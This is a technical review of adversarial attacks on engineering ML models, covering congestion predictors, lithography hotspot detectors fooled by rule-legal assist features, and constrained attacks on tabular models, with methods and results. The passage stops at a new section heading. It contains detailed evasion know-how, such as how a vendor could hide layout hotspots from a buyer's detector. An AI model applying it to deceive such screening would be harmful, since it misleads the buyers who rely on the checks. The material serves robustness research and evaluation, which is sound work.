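# Keeping adversarial changes to layout and engineering data valid, small and within the training distribution

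## What a perturbed engineering input has to preserve

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to make the model predict wrongly. In the best-known examples, a researcher alters the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labeled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a broader definition that includes any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as a real one. In most tests on engineering data, the tester starts with an original data point, called the clean input, and turns it into a perturbed input on which the trained model under test, called the predictor, goes wrong.

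Chip design is a clear example, but it requires some vocabulary. A cell is a small ready-made circuit, such as a logic gate. A net is a group of cell terminals that must be electrically connected to each other. Placement sets each cell's position on the chip. Routing finds paths for the wires of all the nets, first roughly, on a grid of rectangles called G-Cells (global routing), and then exactly. Congestion occurs where more wires need to cross a region than can fit. A lithography hotspot is a part of the layout that is likely to print badly when the factory transfers the pattern to silicon.

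Routing is slow, so designers want to know about congestion beforehand. A forecast made from the placement alone lets them compare placements without routing each one, according to *Towards Machine Learning for Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2022). In *On Robustness and Generalization of ML-Based Congestion Predictors*, Holtz and Cheng (2024) attacked such forecasts. They moved 1% of the cells in a layout but kept each one inside its own G-Cell, so the global routing and the resulting congestion did not change. One predictor's overall congestion score still fell from 0.010 to 0.0012, a forecast of almost no congestion. When they instead picked 1% of the cells at random and moved them as far as the G-Cells allowed, the score went to 0.012. These random moves were at least as large, so the drop came from the choice of cells and directions.

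The usual way to find such moves is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x is the clean input, xᵗ the attempt after t steps, y the correct answer, θ the predictor's parameters and L the loss, which measures the prediction's error. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each input element increases the loss. The attack moves every element by a step α in that direction, and the projection Π then moves the result to the nearest point in the feasible set x + S, which contains the perturbed inputs the test allows. Testers usually restart from several random points and keep the worst result. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on individual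 test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is the main reason to trust PGD as a strong attack. Their feasible sets let every pixel change a little, so the finding may not hold when only a few elements can change. Holtz and Cheng use the same gradient step and projection with a different feasible set. In one version they replace L with the predicted congestion, so the attack doesn't need the correct answer.

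### Why invisibility to a person is a poor standard

For photographs, Mądry and colleagues chose S to capture what looks alike to a viewer. This suits pictures because almost anyone can check that an altered picture still shows the same animal. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) give two reasons why this choice does not carry over to tables. Table fields are not interchangeable the way pixels are, and without expert knowledge most people cannot tell what a row's correct label is or whether someone has altered the row.

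Ballet and colleagues therefore imagine an expert as the checker. A loan officer looks closely at an applicant's income and barely at the number of pets, so they weight each change by the importance of its field. On four credit datasets, their attack's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as those of DeepFool, an attack built for images, but smaller once weighted. Which attack is less perceptible therefore depends on how much attention the checker gives each field. The weights are the correlations between each field and the label, and no real expert examined the rows.

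In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) used one attack to alter both a photograph of a koala and a record from a diabetes dataset. The photograph looked untouched, but the changes to the record were obvious. They count sensor readings as tabular data, and visual inspection is perhaps even less useful for a sensor profile, because a small bump in a temperature curve may be ordinary noise or physically impossible, depending on the equipment that produced it.

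A change can also be visible without invalidating the test. In *The Dark Side*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2022) used PGD to alter a map of a chip's clock tree, the network that carries the timing signal, and the congestion forecast became almost meaningless. The change was visible, which they count as a weakness compared with attacks on photographs. But such a map normally passes from one program to another, often without anyone opening it.

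The more serious doubt is whether any chip could produce the altered map. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the general difficulty the inverse feature-mapping problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. A model reads features computed from a real object, and after an attack alters those features, there may be no way to get from them back to an object. Software computes a clock-tree map from a layout, and plain PGD on the map doesn't guarantee that any layout would produce the new one. Holtz and Cheng avoid this problem by moving the cells themselves, so that the maps change as a result.

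### Four requirements

When people can't judge a perturbed input by eye, a tester has to specify which properties it must preserve. Papers tend to conflate several of these.

A perturbed input is valid if it obeys the rules that every real input of its kind obeys, such as a minimum spacing between wires. It is small if it is close to the clean input by a stated measure, such as the number of elements that differ. It is in-distribution if it could plausibly have come from the source that produced the training data. Its correct answer, which is what the reference tool, simulator or real system would return, must also be unchanged or at least known, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the predictor is wrong.

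An input can meet any of these requirements and fail another. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, mentions a table in which total debt equals mortgage debt plus credit-card debt. Adding one euro to the total without changing either part is a tiny change, but it makes the row invalid. The review also describes a loan applicant whose status goes from "employed" to "unemployed". The new row is valid and differs from the old one in a single field, but the bank would now be right to refuse the loan, so a model that changes its decision has not made a mistake.

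An input can also have a known correct answer and still fall outside the training distribution. For example, a predictor trained on layouts for a 28-nanometre manufacturing process might be given a real layout for a 5-nanometre one. The routing tool will return the correct answer for that layout, but models typically do not carry over between these processes without retraining, according to *Graph Computation Meets Circuit Algebra* (2026). Conversely, replacing a clean layout with another from the same test set keeps the input in-distribution, but the new layout may be very different from the original.

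The congestion attack satisfies some requirements but leaves others open. Its changes are small by cell count, and the G-Cell limit preserves the correct answer. Holtz and Cheng call the result valid, meaning that the global routing is preserved. Their feasible set allows cells to overlap and to sit off the sites where a manufacturable placement would put them. Checking whether the moved cells still resemble a placement from the training data requires a separate test.

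The requirement about the correct answer is harder to meet when the predictor returns a number. A class label usually stays the same after a small change to the input, but a temperature or a delay shifts at least slightly with almost any change. The literature offers little help, since 58 of the 61 attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues catalogue address classification. Among the exceptions, Kong and Ge measure the percentage difference between the model's predictions before and after the attack. This measures sensitivity, so a predictor that correctly follows a real change in the system will score badly. Gupta and colleagues add the distance between the new prediction and the true target value, which is closer to what a tester needs if the target is the correct answer for the perturbed input. If it is the correct answer for the clean input, the comparison is sound only where the two correct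 answers are nearly equal.

### How papers define validity and plausibility

He et al. group seven properties under "imperceptibility". Distance from the original, number of changed fields, and changes to fields that normally vary little all concern smallness. Three more, covering fixed fields, permitted values and dependencies between fields, concern validity. The seventh, deviation, is meant to keep the perturbed input within the data distribution. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which scales differences by the variances and correlations of the fields. However, they measure this distance from the clean input to the perturbed one, not from the mean of the data, so an outlier that the attack barely moves still gets an excellent score. Deviation is in effect another, better-scaled measure of smallness. None of the seven properties requires the correct answer to stay the same after the perturbation.

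Pierazzi and colleagues started from software, where an attacker has to produce a working program, and their scheme is stricter on that point. They ask which modifications the attacker can make, whether the object keeps its meaning, whether it is plausible, and whether the change survives preprocessing, the routine cleaning before the model reads the input. They check meaning by running tests on both versions of the program, which comes close to checking the correct answer. Preprocessing matters for chips too, because a tool that snaps every cell to its nearest permitted site could undo a shift of a fraction of a site. They define a plausible object as one that looks to a person like a valid member of the data distribution, and they accept that checking this may need manual inspection.

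Dyrmishi and colleagues use three terms that roughly match the requirements above. Feasibility corresponds to validity and covers which fields may change, what values they may take and how they depend on one another. Semantic preservation means that the true label stays the same. Plausibility means that the input is realistic and coherent within the expected distribution, particularly to an observer or expert. Of the 53 studies, 44 considered feasibility, 11 plausibility and only 6 semantic preservation. So most published attacks on tables come with some evidence that the altered rows obey rules, but no check that the model's new answer is wrong.

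The 11 studies that considered plausibility did not agree on a definition. The table lists several of the working definitions the review found, each beside the requirement it seems to relate to.

| What the studies used as plausibility | Requirement it bears on |
|---|---|
| Rounding whole-number fields and keeping values between a minimum and a maximum | Valid, one field at a time |
| A limit on the numerical size of the change | Small |
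| Larger changes only in fields that experts consider less important | Small, as a particular checker would see it |
| Substituting only values already seen in real phishing examples | Valid, and in-distribution for each field taken alone |
| Distance to the nearest neighbour in the training data | In-distribution, roughly |

A claim that perturbed inputs are "plausible" therefore means little until the reader knows how plausibility was computed. Five further studies in the review accepted plausibility as a requirement but disputed how strictly it should apply. Gressel and colleagues, for example, would judge plausibility on the original object rather than the features extracted from it, since a change that looks large in the features may be trivial in the object.

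### Two purposes of a test

Part of this disagreement arises because testers have different goals. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish defending a system against a real adversary from measuring its worst-case behaviour, and point out that the motive for a test should determine how testers run it.

A realistic attacker in chip design is a vendor who sells finished blocks of circuitry. The buyer screens each block with a model that detects lithography hotspots, and a vendor with a poor layout could add small shapes that make the detector miss them. Xie and colleagues consider this a practical threat, but they think an outsider would find it harder to alter the inputs of a congestion predictor, which sits deep inside a company's own design flow. The vendor's layout must pass whatever checks the buyer performs. It has to be close to the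 original layout, or typical of the training data, only if someone checks for that. The changes must also leave the hotspot in place, because removing it would repair the layout.

Some attackers are not bound even by that last condition. According to the 2025 review, Kireev and colleagues argue that a threat is real whenever the adversary reaches the goal with a feasible input, even if the true label changes. Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that attackers normally need stealth. They order attackers by freedom, from those whose changes must be indistinguishable from the original to those who may submit any input. For example, people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop and re-film the picture openly because their viewers do not mind. Gilmer and colleagues argue that a paper claiming a security motive should describe at least one believable attacker who fits the limits it sets.

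A stress test run on behalf of ordinary users does not need to deceive anyone, and it can find rare faults more efficiently than random testing. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, while a directed search may find it. Chip design needs such tests because an engineer can check a forecast only by running the slow tool it was meant to replace, so errors can pass unnoticed. *Graph Computation Meets Circuit Algebra* rates a confident error at signoff, the last check before manufacture, as far worse than an uncertain answer.

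To show how a model will behave in ordinary use, a perturbed input must be valid and have a known correct answer. Staying within the training distribution also matters more here than it does to an attacker, because a failure on inputs that no user will submit is weak evidence about ordinary use. Keeping the change small matters less than its prominence in the literature suggests. Carlini and colleagues explain that the size limit assumes that small changes leave the true class unchanged. An engineer who can run the simulator on the perturbed input doesn't need that assumption and can test larger changes. If one run takes a day, the engineer can instead use a tight size limit or a rule such as the G-Cell boundary.

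They also defend simple size limits by arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. This argument is persuasive for photographs, because nearly every slightly altered photograph is still a possible one. It is less persuasive for tables and layouts, because many slightly altered versions break a rule, and the model may fail only on those. Even if the model also fails on valid inputs, the attack success rate (the share of tested inputs on which the attack reaches its goal) does not estimate how often users will encounter a failure, because the attack searches for the worst case regardless of how rarely it occurs.

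## Enforcing design rules when layout geometry is changed

Work on lithography hotspots was the first to show how an attack on a chip-design model can obey hard rules. A factory prints a layout by shining light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern. The smallest shapes on a modern chip are much smaller than the wavelength of that light, so neighbouring shapes disturb each other's image. Together with slight variations in the process, this produces hotspots. Engineers can find hotspots by simulating the optics, but this takes very long for a whole chip. They therefore also train convolutional neural networks, which are built for images, to recognise hotspots in small square cut-outs of the layout called clips.

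One remedy for bad printing is to add sub-resolution assist features (SRAFs), small rectangles on the mask that are too narrow to print themselves but help the shapes around them print closer to their intended size. They connect to nothing, so adding one doesn't change the circuit's function, which also makes them convenient for an attacker. But an attacker can't put them just anywhere, because every layout has to pass a design rule check (DRC), in which a program compares the shapes with the factory's list of minimum widths, spacings and similar limits.

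### Inserting assist features one at a time

*Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the first attack of this kind, in which a vendor adds SRAFs to hide hotspots. The paper's clips contain vias, the vertical connections between two metal layers. Each via is a square with 70-nanometre sides, and each clip is 2,000 nanometres across.

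Liu and colleagues had to make their own data set of 10,403 clips because the standard public benchmark, from a 2012 contest, doesn't include design rules or simulation settings. Without these, nobody can check whether an altered clip is legal or whether it is still a hotspot. They placed vias at random where the wires of two metal layers cross, deleted those that broke a rule, and used a commercial tool to add SRAFs and simulate the printing. The simulation gives the distance between the intended and the printed edge at the middle of each side of every via. A clip counts as a hotspot if any of these distances exceeds 2 nanometres, and about a third of the clips were hotspots.

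They trained two networks, a 9-layer Network A and a 15-layer Network B, on 8,000 of the clips. Neither is a good detector. On the remaining clips, A missed 29% of the hotspots and B missed 28%, and both wrongly flagged 28% of the clips without hotspots. The attack success rates below cover only hotspots that the network detected before the attack.

The attack may change a clip only by adding SRAFs that obey four rules:

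- They go on the SRAF layer, so the vias never move.
- Each is a rectangle 40 nanometres wide and between 40 and 90 long.
- Any two SRAFs are at least 40 nanometres apart.
- None overlaps the forbidden zone, which extends 100 nanometres from the edges of each via.

In the experiments, Liu and colleagues used rectangles of six lengths, placed them all horizontally, and tried positions 40 nanometres apart. This gives a typical clip roughly 1,600 possible insertions.

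Before the networks receive a layout, preprocessing uses a discrete cosine transform to describe each block of 100 by 100 pixels as a sum of waves, and keeps only the coefficients for the 32 or 36 lowest frequencies. An attacker who altered these coefficients would have to turn them back into a layout (the inverse feature-mapping problem). This is difficult because preprocessing discarded the other frequencies and the reconstructed image may not consist of legal black-and-white rectangles. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by making the transform the network's first layer, which let them compute gradients for the pixels.

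The attack then inserts one rectangle at a time. It computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel and adds up the gradients inside each legal rectangle. The sum estimates how much inserting that rectangle would lower the predicted hotspot probability. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes tiny changes, while an insertion switches pixels fully from 0 to 1. The attack therefore tries the 180 rectangles with the best sums and keeps the one that lowers the probability most. It repeats this until the network no longer predicts a hotspot or the clip has 20 new SRAFs. A second version, for attackers who can query the network but cannot see its internals, tries every legal rectangle. On Network A, this version took about 350 seconds per clip, compared with 9 for the gradient version.

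### Confirming that the hotspot is still there

SRAFs are meant to repair hotspots, so a network that changes its prediction after an insertion may be right. Liu and colleagues therefore simulated the perturbed clips with the same settings that produced the original labels. The table shows their results for 500 clips with the gradient version and 150 with the exhaustive version. The column "Successful on both counts" is the product of the two columns before it.

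| Attack | Prediction flipped | Of these, still a hotspot | Successful on both counts | SRAFs added (average) | Area added (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Network A | 99.7% | 84.4% | 84% | 5.3 | 0.3% |
| Gradient, Network B | 85.5% | 77.4% | 66% | 8.3 | 0.5% |
| Exhaustive, Network A | 99.7% | 86.7% | 86% | 4.1 | 0.3% |
| Exhaustive, Network B | 93.3% | 77.9% | 73% | 7.3 | 0.5% |

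The abstract reports an average change of 0.5% of the area and a success rate of up to 99.7%, but these figures come from different networks. More importantly, the 99.7% is the rate of flipped predictions, and between 13% and 23% of the perturbed clips that fooled a network were no longer hotspots. The journal version, *Adversarial Perturbation Attacks on ML-based CAD* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2020), words the claim more carefully, as success in finding perturbations that flip the detector's prediction under a given set of constraints.

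Even knowing that a perturbed clip is still a hotspot gives only coarse information, because the label covers the whole clip. The number of badly printed spots rose in some perturbed clips and fell or stayed the same in others. A clip can therefore keep its label even if the attack fixed one via and made another print badly.

Network B was harder to fool, and more of the clips that did fool it had really been repaired. Liu and colleagues suggest that B may have learned more of the actual optics, so that shapes that lower its hotspot probability also tend to improve printing. They did not test this explanation.

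In an appendix, Liu and colleagues report an attack without re-simulation. They trained another detector on the 2012 contest data, where it caught 92.7% of hotspots, and fooled it on 127 of 164 clips (77.4%). They had to infer the design rules from the layouts, and instead of SRAFs they inserted shapes that print. These insertions covered 2.1% of the area on average, at least four times as much as in the main experiment, where the attack repaired a sizeable minority of the hotspots. The 77.4% is therefore best read only as the rate of changed predictions, although Liu and colleagues argue that such small changes are unlikely to have repaired the hotspots.

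Re-simulation also made a defence possible. Liu and colleagues attacked the 2,070 training hotspots that Network A had detected, and obtained 1,725 perturbed clips that the network missed but that were still hotspots in simulation. They labelled these clips "hotspot", added them to the training data and retrained the network. Without the simulator, some clips that were no longer hotspots would have been given the same label. Retraining reduced the gradient attack's success rate from 99.7% to 73.6%, and another round with 2,141 more clips reduced it to 37.2%, while accuracy on ordinary clips stayed the same. The evaluation used the same gradient attack that had produced the training clips, so the 37.2% may not hold for a different attack.

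### Choosing among legal candidates

Liu and colleagues pick each rectangle separately and can only add. In 2021, several of the same researchers proposed choosing all the changes together and allowing removals as well. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Attacking a CNN-based Layout Hotspot Detector Using Group Gradient Method*, begin by listing candidate changes. Each candidate Xᵢ is an array the size of the clip. If the candidate inserts an SRAF, the array has the value 1 inside the new rectangle and 0 elsewhere. If it removes an existing SRAF, the value inside is −1. A variable αᵢ records whether the attack uses the candidate (1) or not (0). The attack is then an optimisation problem:

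$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\lVert \sum_i \alpha_i X_i \Big\rVert_F^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad f\Big(X+\sum_i \alpha_i X_i;\,W\Big)<0,\qquad \alpha_i+\alpha_j\le 1\ \ \text{for all } (i,j)\in C,\qquad \alpha_i\in\{0,1\}$$

X is the clean clip, and f is the score of a network with weights W, positive for a hotspot and negative otherwise. The first line is the sum of the squared pixel changes, which equals the altered area in pixels as long as the rectangles do not overlap. C is the set of conflicting pairs of candidates, which are legal separately but would break a rule together, for example because they are too close. The condition αᵢ + αⱼ ≤ 1 stops the attack from using both.

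A small invented case shows how the parts work together. Suppose there are four candidates, with one pixel per square nanometre:

- X₁ inserts a 40 × 40 rectangle (1,600 pixels).
- X₂ inserts a 40 × 50 rectangle (2,000 pixels) only 20 nanometres from X₁, so the two conflict.
- X₃ inserts a 40 × 60 rectangle (2,400 pixels).
- X₄ removes an existing 40 × 80 SRAF (3,200 pixels).

Suppose also that the score is f = 1 − 0.6α₁ − 0.5α₂ − 0.3α₃ − 0.6α₄. In a real network the effect of one shape depends on the others, but a simple sum is enough here. No single candidate brings the score below zero. Of the 16 possible combinations, the conflict rules out the four that contain both X₁ and X₂. These are the ones that matter most:

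| Candidates used | Score f | Pixels changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | −0.1 | 3,600 | Flips the prediction but breaks the spacing rule |
| X₁ and X₃ | 0.1 | 4,000 | Legal, but the network still predicts a hotspot |
| X₁ and X₄ | −0.2 | 4,800 | Legal and flips the prediction: the solution |
| X₂ and X₄ | −0.1 | 5,200 | Legal and flips the prediction, but changes more |

The spacing rule raises the smallest successful change from 3,600 to 4,800 pixels. An attack that ignored the rule would make the network look more fragile than it is on real layouts.

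About a hundred candidates give too many combinations to check, so Yang and colleagues let each αᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, as if a shape could be partly present. They also replace the changed area with the sum of the squared αᵢ, which is much faster to compute, and minimise this sum plus a multiple of f by gradient descent. They then add whole candidates to the clip, starting with the largest αᵢ, until the prediction flips or the attack reaches its limit. When shapes are added whole, the sum is just the number of candidates added, so in the invented case it is the same for X₁ and X₄ as for X₂ and X₄. Yang and colleagues derive a bound on the extra area this can add, and recommend few insertions and similar shapes to keep it small.

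They also drop the conflict condition. Their program scans the clip and accepts a new rectangle only if it is legal together with the existing shapes and every rectangle accepted so far, so the list contains no conflicting pairs. The drawback is that the scan order determines which rectangle in a conflicting pair is kept, before the optimisation begins. If the scan reached X₂ first, it would discard X₁, and the best remaining attack would change 5,200 pixels. The program also checks insertions against SRAFs that the attack might later remove, so it cannot replace an SRAF with another in the same place.

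Yang and colleagues tested the method on four groups of 400 hotspot clips, using a detector trained on 34,356 clips. The detector caught 83.9% of the hotspots before the attack, 61.8% when the attack could change one SRAF, and 45.8% when it could change three. On the same clips, the earlier method of Liu and colleagues reduced detection to 73.4% and 56.1%, respectively. In a clip shown in the conference slides, Yang and colleagues needed three changes, which lowered the score from 0.60 to 0.50, then 0.08, then −1.04.

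When only one change is made, the advantage cannot come from combining changes well. The option of removing SRAFs may explain part of the advantage, but the comparison does not separate its effect from that of the new way of ranking candidates.

Yang and colleagues state that the perturbed clips must still be hotspots, but their optimisation does not enforce this, and they report no re-simulation. If their attack repaired hotspots as often as the earlier one, perhaps a fifth of its successes would be invalid. The true share could well be lower, since removing an assist feature will usually make the printing worse.

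### Rejecting, repairing or constructing

Both attacks search only among changes that obey the design rules, so every layout they produce is valid. A tester could instead run an ordinary attack and enforce the rules afterwards.

*CAPTIVE* (Afandizadeh Zargari, AshrafiAmiri and colleagues, 2021) enforces design rules on changes meant to protect chips from copyists who photograph a chip's layers and use a neural network to recognise the logic gates. It first lets standard image attacks alter any pixels of a layer. It then moves a window across the picture. The window's size depends on λ, the length unit of the manufacturing technology. Where the attack has changed more than half of the pixels in the window, *CAPTIVE* turns the whole window into a solid block, unless the block would be closer than 2λ to an existing shape.

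This repair weakened every attack that Afandizadeh Zargari and colleagues tried. On images of the metal layer, the strongest attack reduced the recognition network's accuracy from 99.8% to 32.7% before the conversion to blocks and to 38.9% after it. On the contact layer, one attack reduced accuracy to 51% before the conversion and to 72.4% after it. Across both layers and all three attacks, the conversion restored between 5 and 21 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers reason that the blocks' size and spacing satisfy the rule check. They did not compare the layout with the circuit diagram to confirm that the gates still work, but left this as a next step.

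Repair of this kind is a loose form of the projection step in PGD. Projection is easy when every element has its own limits, as with Holtz and Cheng's G-Cells. Spacing rules make it harder because they link shapes to one another. Moving a rectangle away from one neighbour may push it into the next, so finding the nearest legal layout requires a search. Afandizadeh Zargari and colleagues do not look for the nearest legal picture, so some of the lost effect may come from their conversion rather than the rules.

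The simplest method is rejection, in which a tester runs the attack, checks the result and discards it if it breaks a rule. This requires a working rule checker but no formula for the rules. It is reasonable when most attempts are legal, but a pixel attack on a layout almost never produces a set of clean rectangles with the right spacing, so nearly every attempt would be wasted. Rejection works better on small parts of a change. Liu and colleagues in effect use it this way when they skip positions that would break a rule before inserting anything. A tester who rejects whole inputs should count them as failed attacks, since leaving them out would inflate the attack success rate.

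For layouts, construction is the best of these options when the tester can write the rules down. Every intermediate result is legal, and the tester uses the gradient to compare only changes that a vendor could make. However, construction can miss legal changes. Liu and colleagues tried only horizontal rectangles at positions 40 nanometres apart, although their rules also allow vertical rectangles and any position with enough space. If such an attack fails, a legal change between the positions it tried may still work.

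### What later studies found

These were early experiments by overlapping groups of researchers, and most of the clips were synthetic. Xie and colleagues later ran the SRAF attack of Liu and colleagues on the data from the 2021 study, and it succeeded on 17.1% of clips. The limit on insertions probably explains part of the gap between this and the earlier 99.7%. Liu and colleagues allowed 20 insertions. When Yang and colleagues ran the same attack on the 2021 data, one insertion fooled the detector on about 12% of the hotspots it had previously caught, and three insertions on about 32%. The detectors and clips also differ, so the 99.7% should not be treated as a general success rate against hotspot detectors.

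The 17.1% is for an undefended detector. Xie and colleagues also trained a detector with a penalty on sharp curvature in the loss around each training clip. The attack succeeded on 14.6% of clips against this detector.

Later in 2022, some of the same researchers adapted that penalty to the design rules in *Robustify ML-Based Lithography Hotspot Detectors* (Pan, Chang and colleagues). They used the four rules from 2019 to map, for each clip, where an attacker could legally insert an SRAF and which existing ones an attacker could remove. Their penalty discourages bending only in the direction of those changes, so the network is not trained to resist pixel changes that no legal layout could contain. The average success rate of the attack by Yang and colleagues was 53.9% lower than against an undefended network and 18.6% lower than against the best of the other defences they tried.

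Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2022) worked on the same task in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Lithography Hotspot Detection*. The finding that a few legal SRAFs can change a detector's prediction has therefore held up beyond the first dataset. How often this happens depends heavily on the detector and the number of changes.

### Legal layouts that nobody would draw

A rule check only compares shapes with a list of limits, so a layout can pass it and still be one that no designer or SRAF tool would produce. Yang and colleagues' program adds a new rectangle to its candidate list only if the rectangle is legal together with all the previous ones. A clip containing every rectangle on the list would therefore pass, though it could have dozens of extra SRAFs packed into the free space. The attack avoids such clips only because it keeps the number of changes small.

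Even a few inserted SRAFs can be unusual compared with the training data. Liu and colleagues generated their data with a commercial tool set to place SRAFs between 100 and 500 nanometres from the vias. Their attack kept the inner limit as the forbidden zone but had no outer limit, so it could place an SRAF farther from the vias than any in the training data. Pan and colleagues added an outer limit to their maps, assuming that an inserted SRAF should not be too far from the vias. This prevents unusually distant SRAFs, but the tool also chooses positions that improve printing, which no spacing rule can express.

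When a detector misses a clip unlike its training data, the cause is harder to identify. According to *LithoHoD* (2024), which proposes combining a detector with a lithography simulator, recent detectors learn only the problem patterns in their training data and generalise poorly to real designs. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that networks give unexpected answers in regions of the input space without training data. A detector that misses a perturbed hotspot may therefore be failing as it would on any unfamiliar layout, and the careful choice of shapes may matter less than it seems. The attack became much less successful once the training data included similar clips, which fits this explanation but also fits the view that the network had simply learned to resist this one attack. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues measured how far their perturbed clips lay from the training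 data, so their results cannot show which explanation is correct.

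## Enforcing rules between the fields of a table

The fields of a table follow different rules, so an altered row can be invalid in several ways. One field may take any number within a range, another only whole numbers, and a third only one of a few categories. Some fields can't change at all, such as a date of birth or the diameter of an installed pipe. Other rules link fields. For example, a total has to equal the sum of its parts, and a contract has to start before it ends.

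Rules about single fields are fairly easy to enforce. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, attacks usually leave the fixed fields unchanged and round or clip the others to permitted values. Rules that link fields are harder to enforce because changing one field may require changing a second, which may be tied to a third.

Categories also need care because most models accept only numbers. A common solution, one-hot encoding, gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. An attack designed for images treats these columns like pixels and may put 0.4 in one and 700 in another.

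### Enforcing only the format

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) measured how much such attacks depend on impossible values. They trained CatBoost, a model made of many decision trees, to detect intrusions in network traffic, and attacked it on 1,000 records from the GeNIS dataset. The model used four fields: the bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. The attacks were black-box, meaning they used only the model's outputs.

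Silva and colleagues ran each attack with and without constraints. To apply the constraints, they let the attack finish, then rounded the byte count to a whole number, set the category column with the highest value to 1 and set the others to 0. HopSkipJump, an attack from image research, changed 81.8% of the predictions without constraints and 42.9% with them. For BoundaryAttack, also from image research, the rate fell from 68.8% to 9.4%.

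The connection state shows why. Each clean record has exactly one state, so the averages of the state columns add up to 1. The unconstrained HopSkipJump attack produced values as high as 247,739 in these columns, and each column averaged more than 700. The constrained version restored the zeros and ones, but the mix of states still differed from the clean data. It introduced some states absent from the 1,000 clean records, including CLO and URH. RST occurred 257 times, compared with 371 in the clean records, but it may not have become rarer, because the lower count covers only the successfully altered records.

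Correcting the format at the end also wastes much of an attack's work. A2PM, an attack designed for tables, keeps numbers within intervals based on the data and replaces categories with combinations that occur together. It changed 89.2% of the predictions and took 0.17 seconds, while the constrained HopSkipJump took 196 seconds.

A weak attack can make a model look safe. Silva and colleagues combine their results into a robustness score from 0 to 100, which discounts changes that are invalid or too large. In the worst case, CatBoost scored 73 against the unconstrained attacks, because the score discounted most of their successes. It scored 13 when the tests included A2PM and constrained versions of those attacks. Nobody checked whether the altered records still described the same kind of traffic, so the changed predictions were not necessarily wrong. The constraints cover only the format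 of each field, and Silva and colleagues leave links between fields to future work.

### Turning declared rules into penalties

If an expert can write the links down, an attack can include them in the loss that it tries to increase. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) introduced this approach after a simpler one had failed, which was to run PGD and then have a solver look for a valid row near the result. The new loss is

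$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \ell(h(x), y) - \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}(x, \omega_i)$$

Here ℓ measures the error of the model h, y is the correct label, and each ωᵢ is a rule. A penalty is zero when its rule holds and grows as the row moves further from satisfying it.

One rule in a dataset of phishing addresses is that the hostname, the part of a web address that identifies the site, can't be longer than the whole address. If a is the hostname's length and u is the address's length, the penalty is max(0, a − u). Suppose the clean address has 40 characters and its hostname has 25, so the penalty is 0. A step of the attack shortens the address to 38 characters and lengthens the hostname to 41, which makes the penalty 3. Even if the step also raises the model's error from 0.5 to 2, the combined loss, which the attack is meant to increase, falls from 0.5 to 2 − 3 = −1. The gradient of the penalty then pushes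 the next step towards a shorter hostname and a longer address.

A penalty only discourages violations, so the attack can still end on an invalid row. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested the 2021 attack on 20 combinations of dataset and neural network and found that it rarely succeeded, lowering accuracy by at most five percentage points.

Their own version, CAPGD, keeps the penalties and adds a repair after every step. When a rule sets one field equal to a formula, the repair overwrites that field with the formula's value. For example, suppose a clean record has a mortgage of €100,000, card debt of €5,000 and total debt of €105,000. If a step changes these to €98,000, €5,500 and €104,500, the repair resets the total to €103,500. The hostname rule is an inequality, so the repair doesn't apply to it and it still depends on its penalty. CAPGD also halves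 its step size when progress stalls, carries over part of the previous step's movement, and starts once from the clean row and once from a random point nearby.

Repairing a row so that it obeys the rules comes after the projection that limits the size of the change, so the repair can push the row back over the limit. The CAPGD evaluation therefore checks the final row again, and counts an attack as successful only if the row obeys every rule, lies within the limit and receives the wrong label.

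On a dataset of loans, CAPGD reduced one network's accuracy on the attacked class from 68.3% to 0.2%. It reduced another network's accuracy from 67.4% to 6.3%, but only to 30.4% without the repair at each step. On the phishing data and a dataset of intensive-care patients, the repair made no measurable difference. A likely reason, at least for the phishing data, is that most of its rules are inequalities and if-then statements, which the repair does not fix.

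On the fourth dataset, which covers network traffic from hijacked computers and has 360 rules, CAPGD did not lower the accuracy of any of the five networks. This was partly a weakness of the attack, because MOEVA, a slower genetic algorithm that breeds and selects altered rows, reduced one network's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. Simonetto and colleagues combined the two in CAA, which runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the rows where CAPGD fails. In 19 of the 20 cases, no other attack did better than CAA. Two of the traffic networks still had accuracies of 94% and 41% after 100 rounds of search, but both fell to zero after 1,000, so high accuracy under a short search is weak evidence of robustness.

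Newer models are vulnerable to the same attack. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) used CAA on TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which learn from large numbers of synthetic tables and can then predict on a new table without retraining. On the loan data, accuracy under attack was 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL.

### Mining rules from the data

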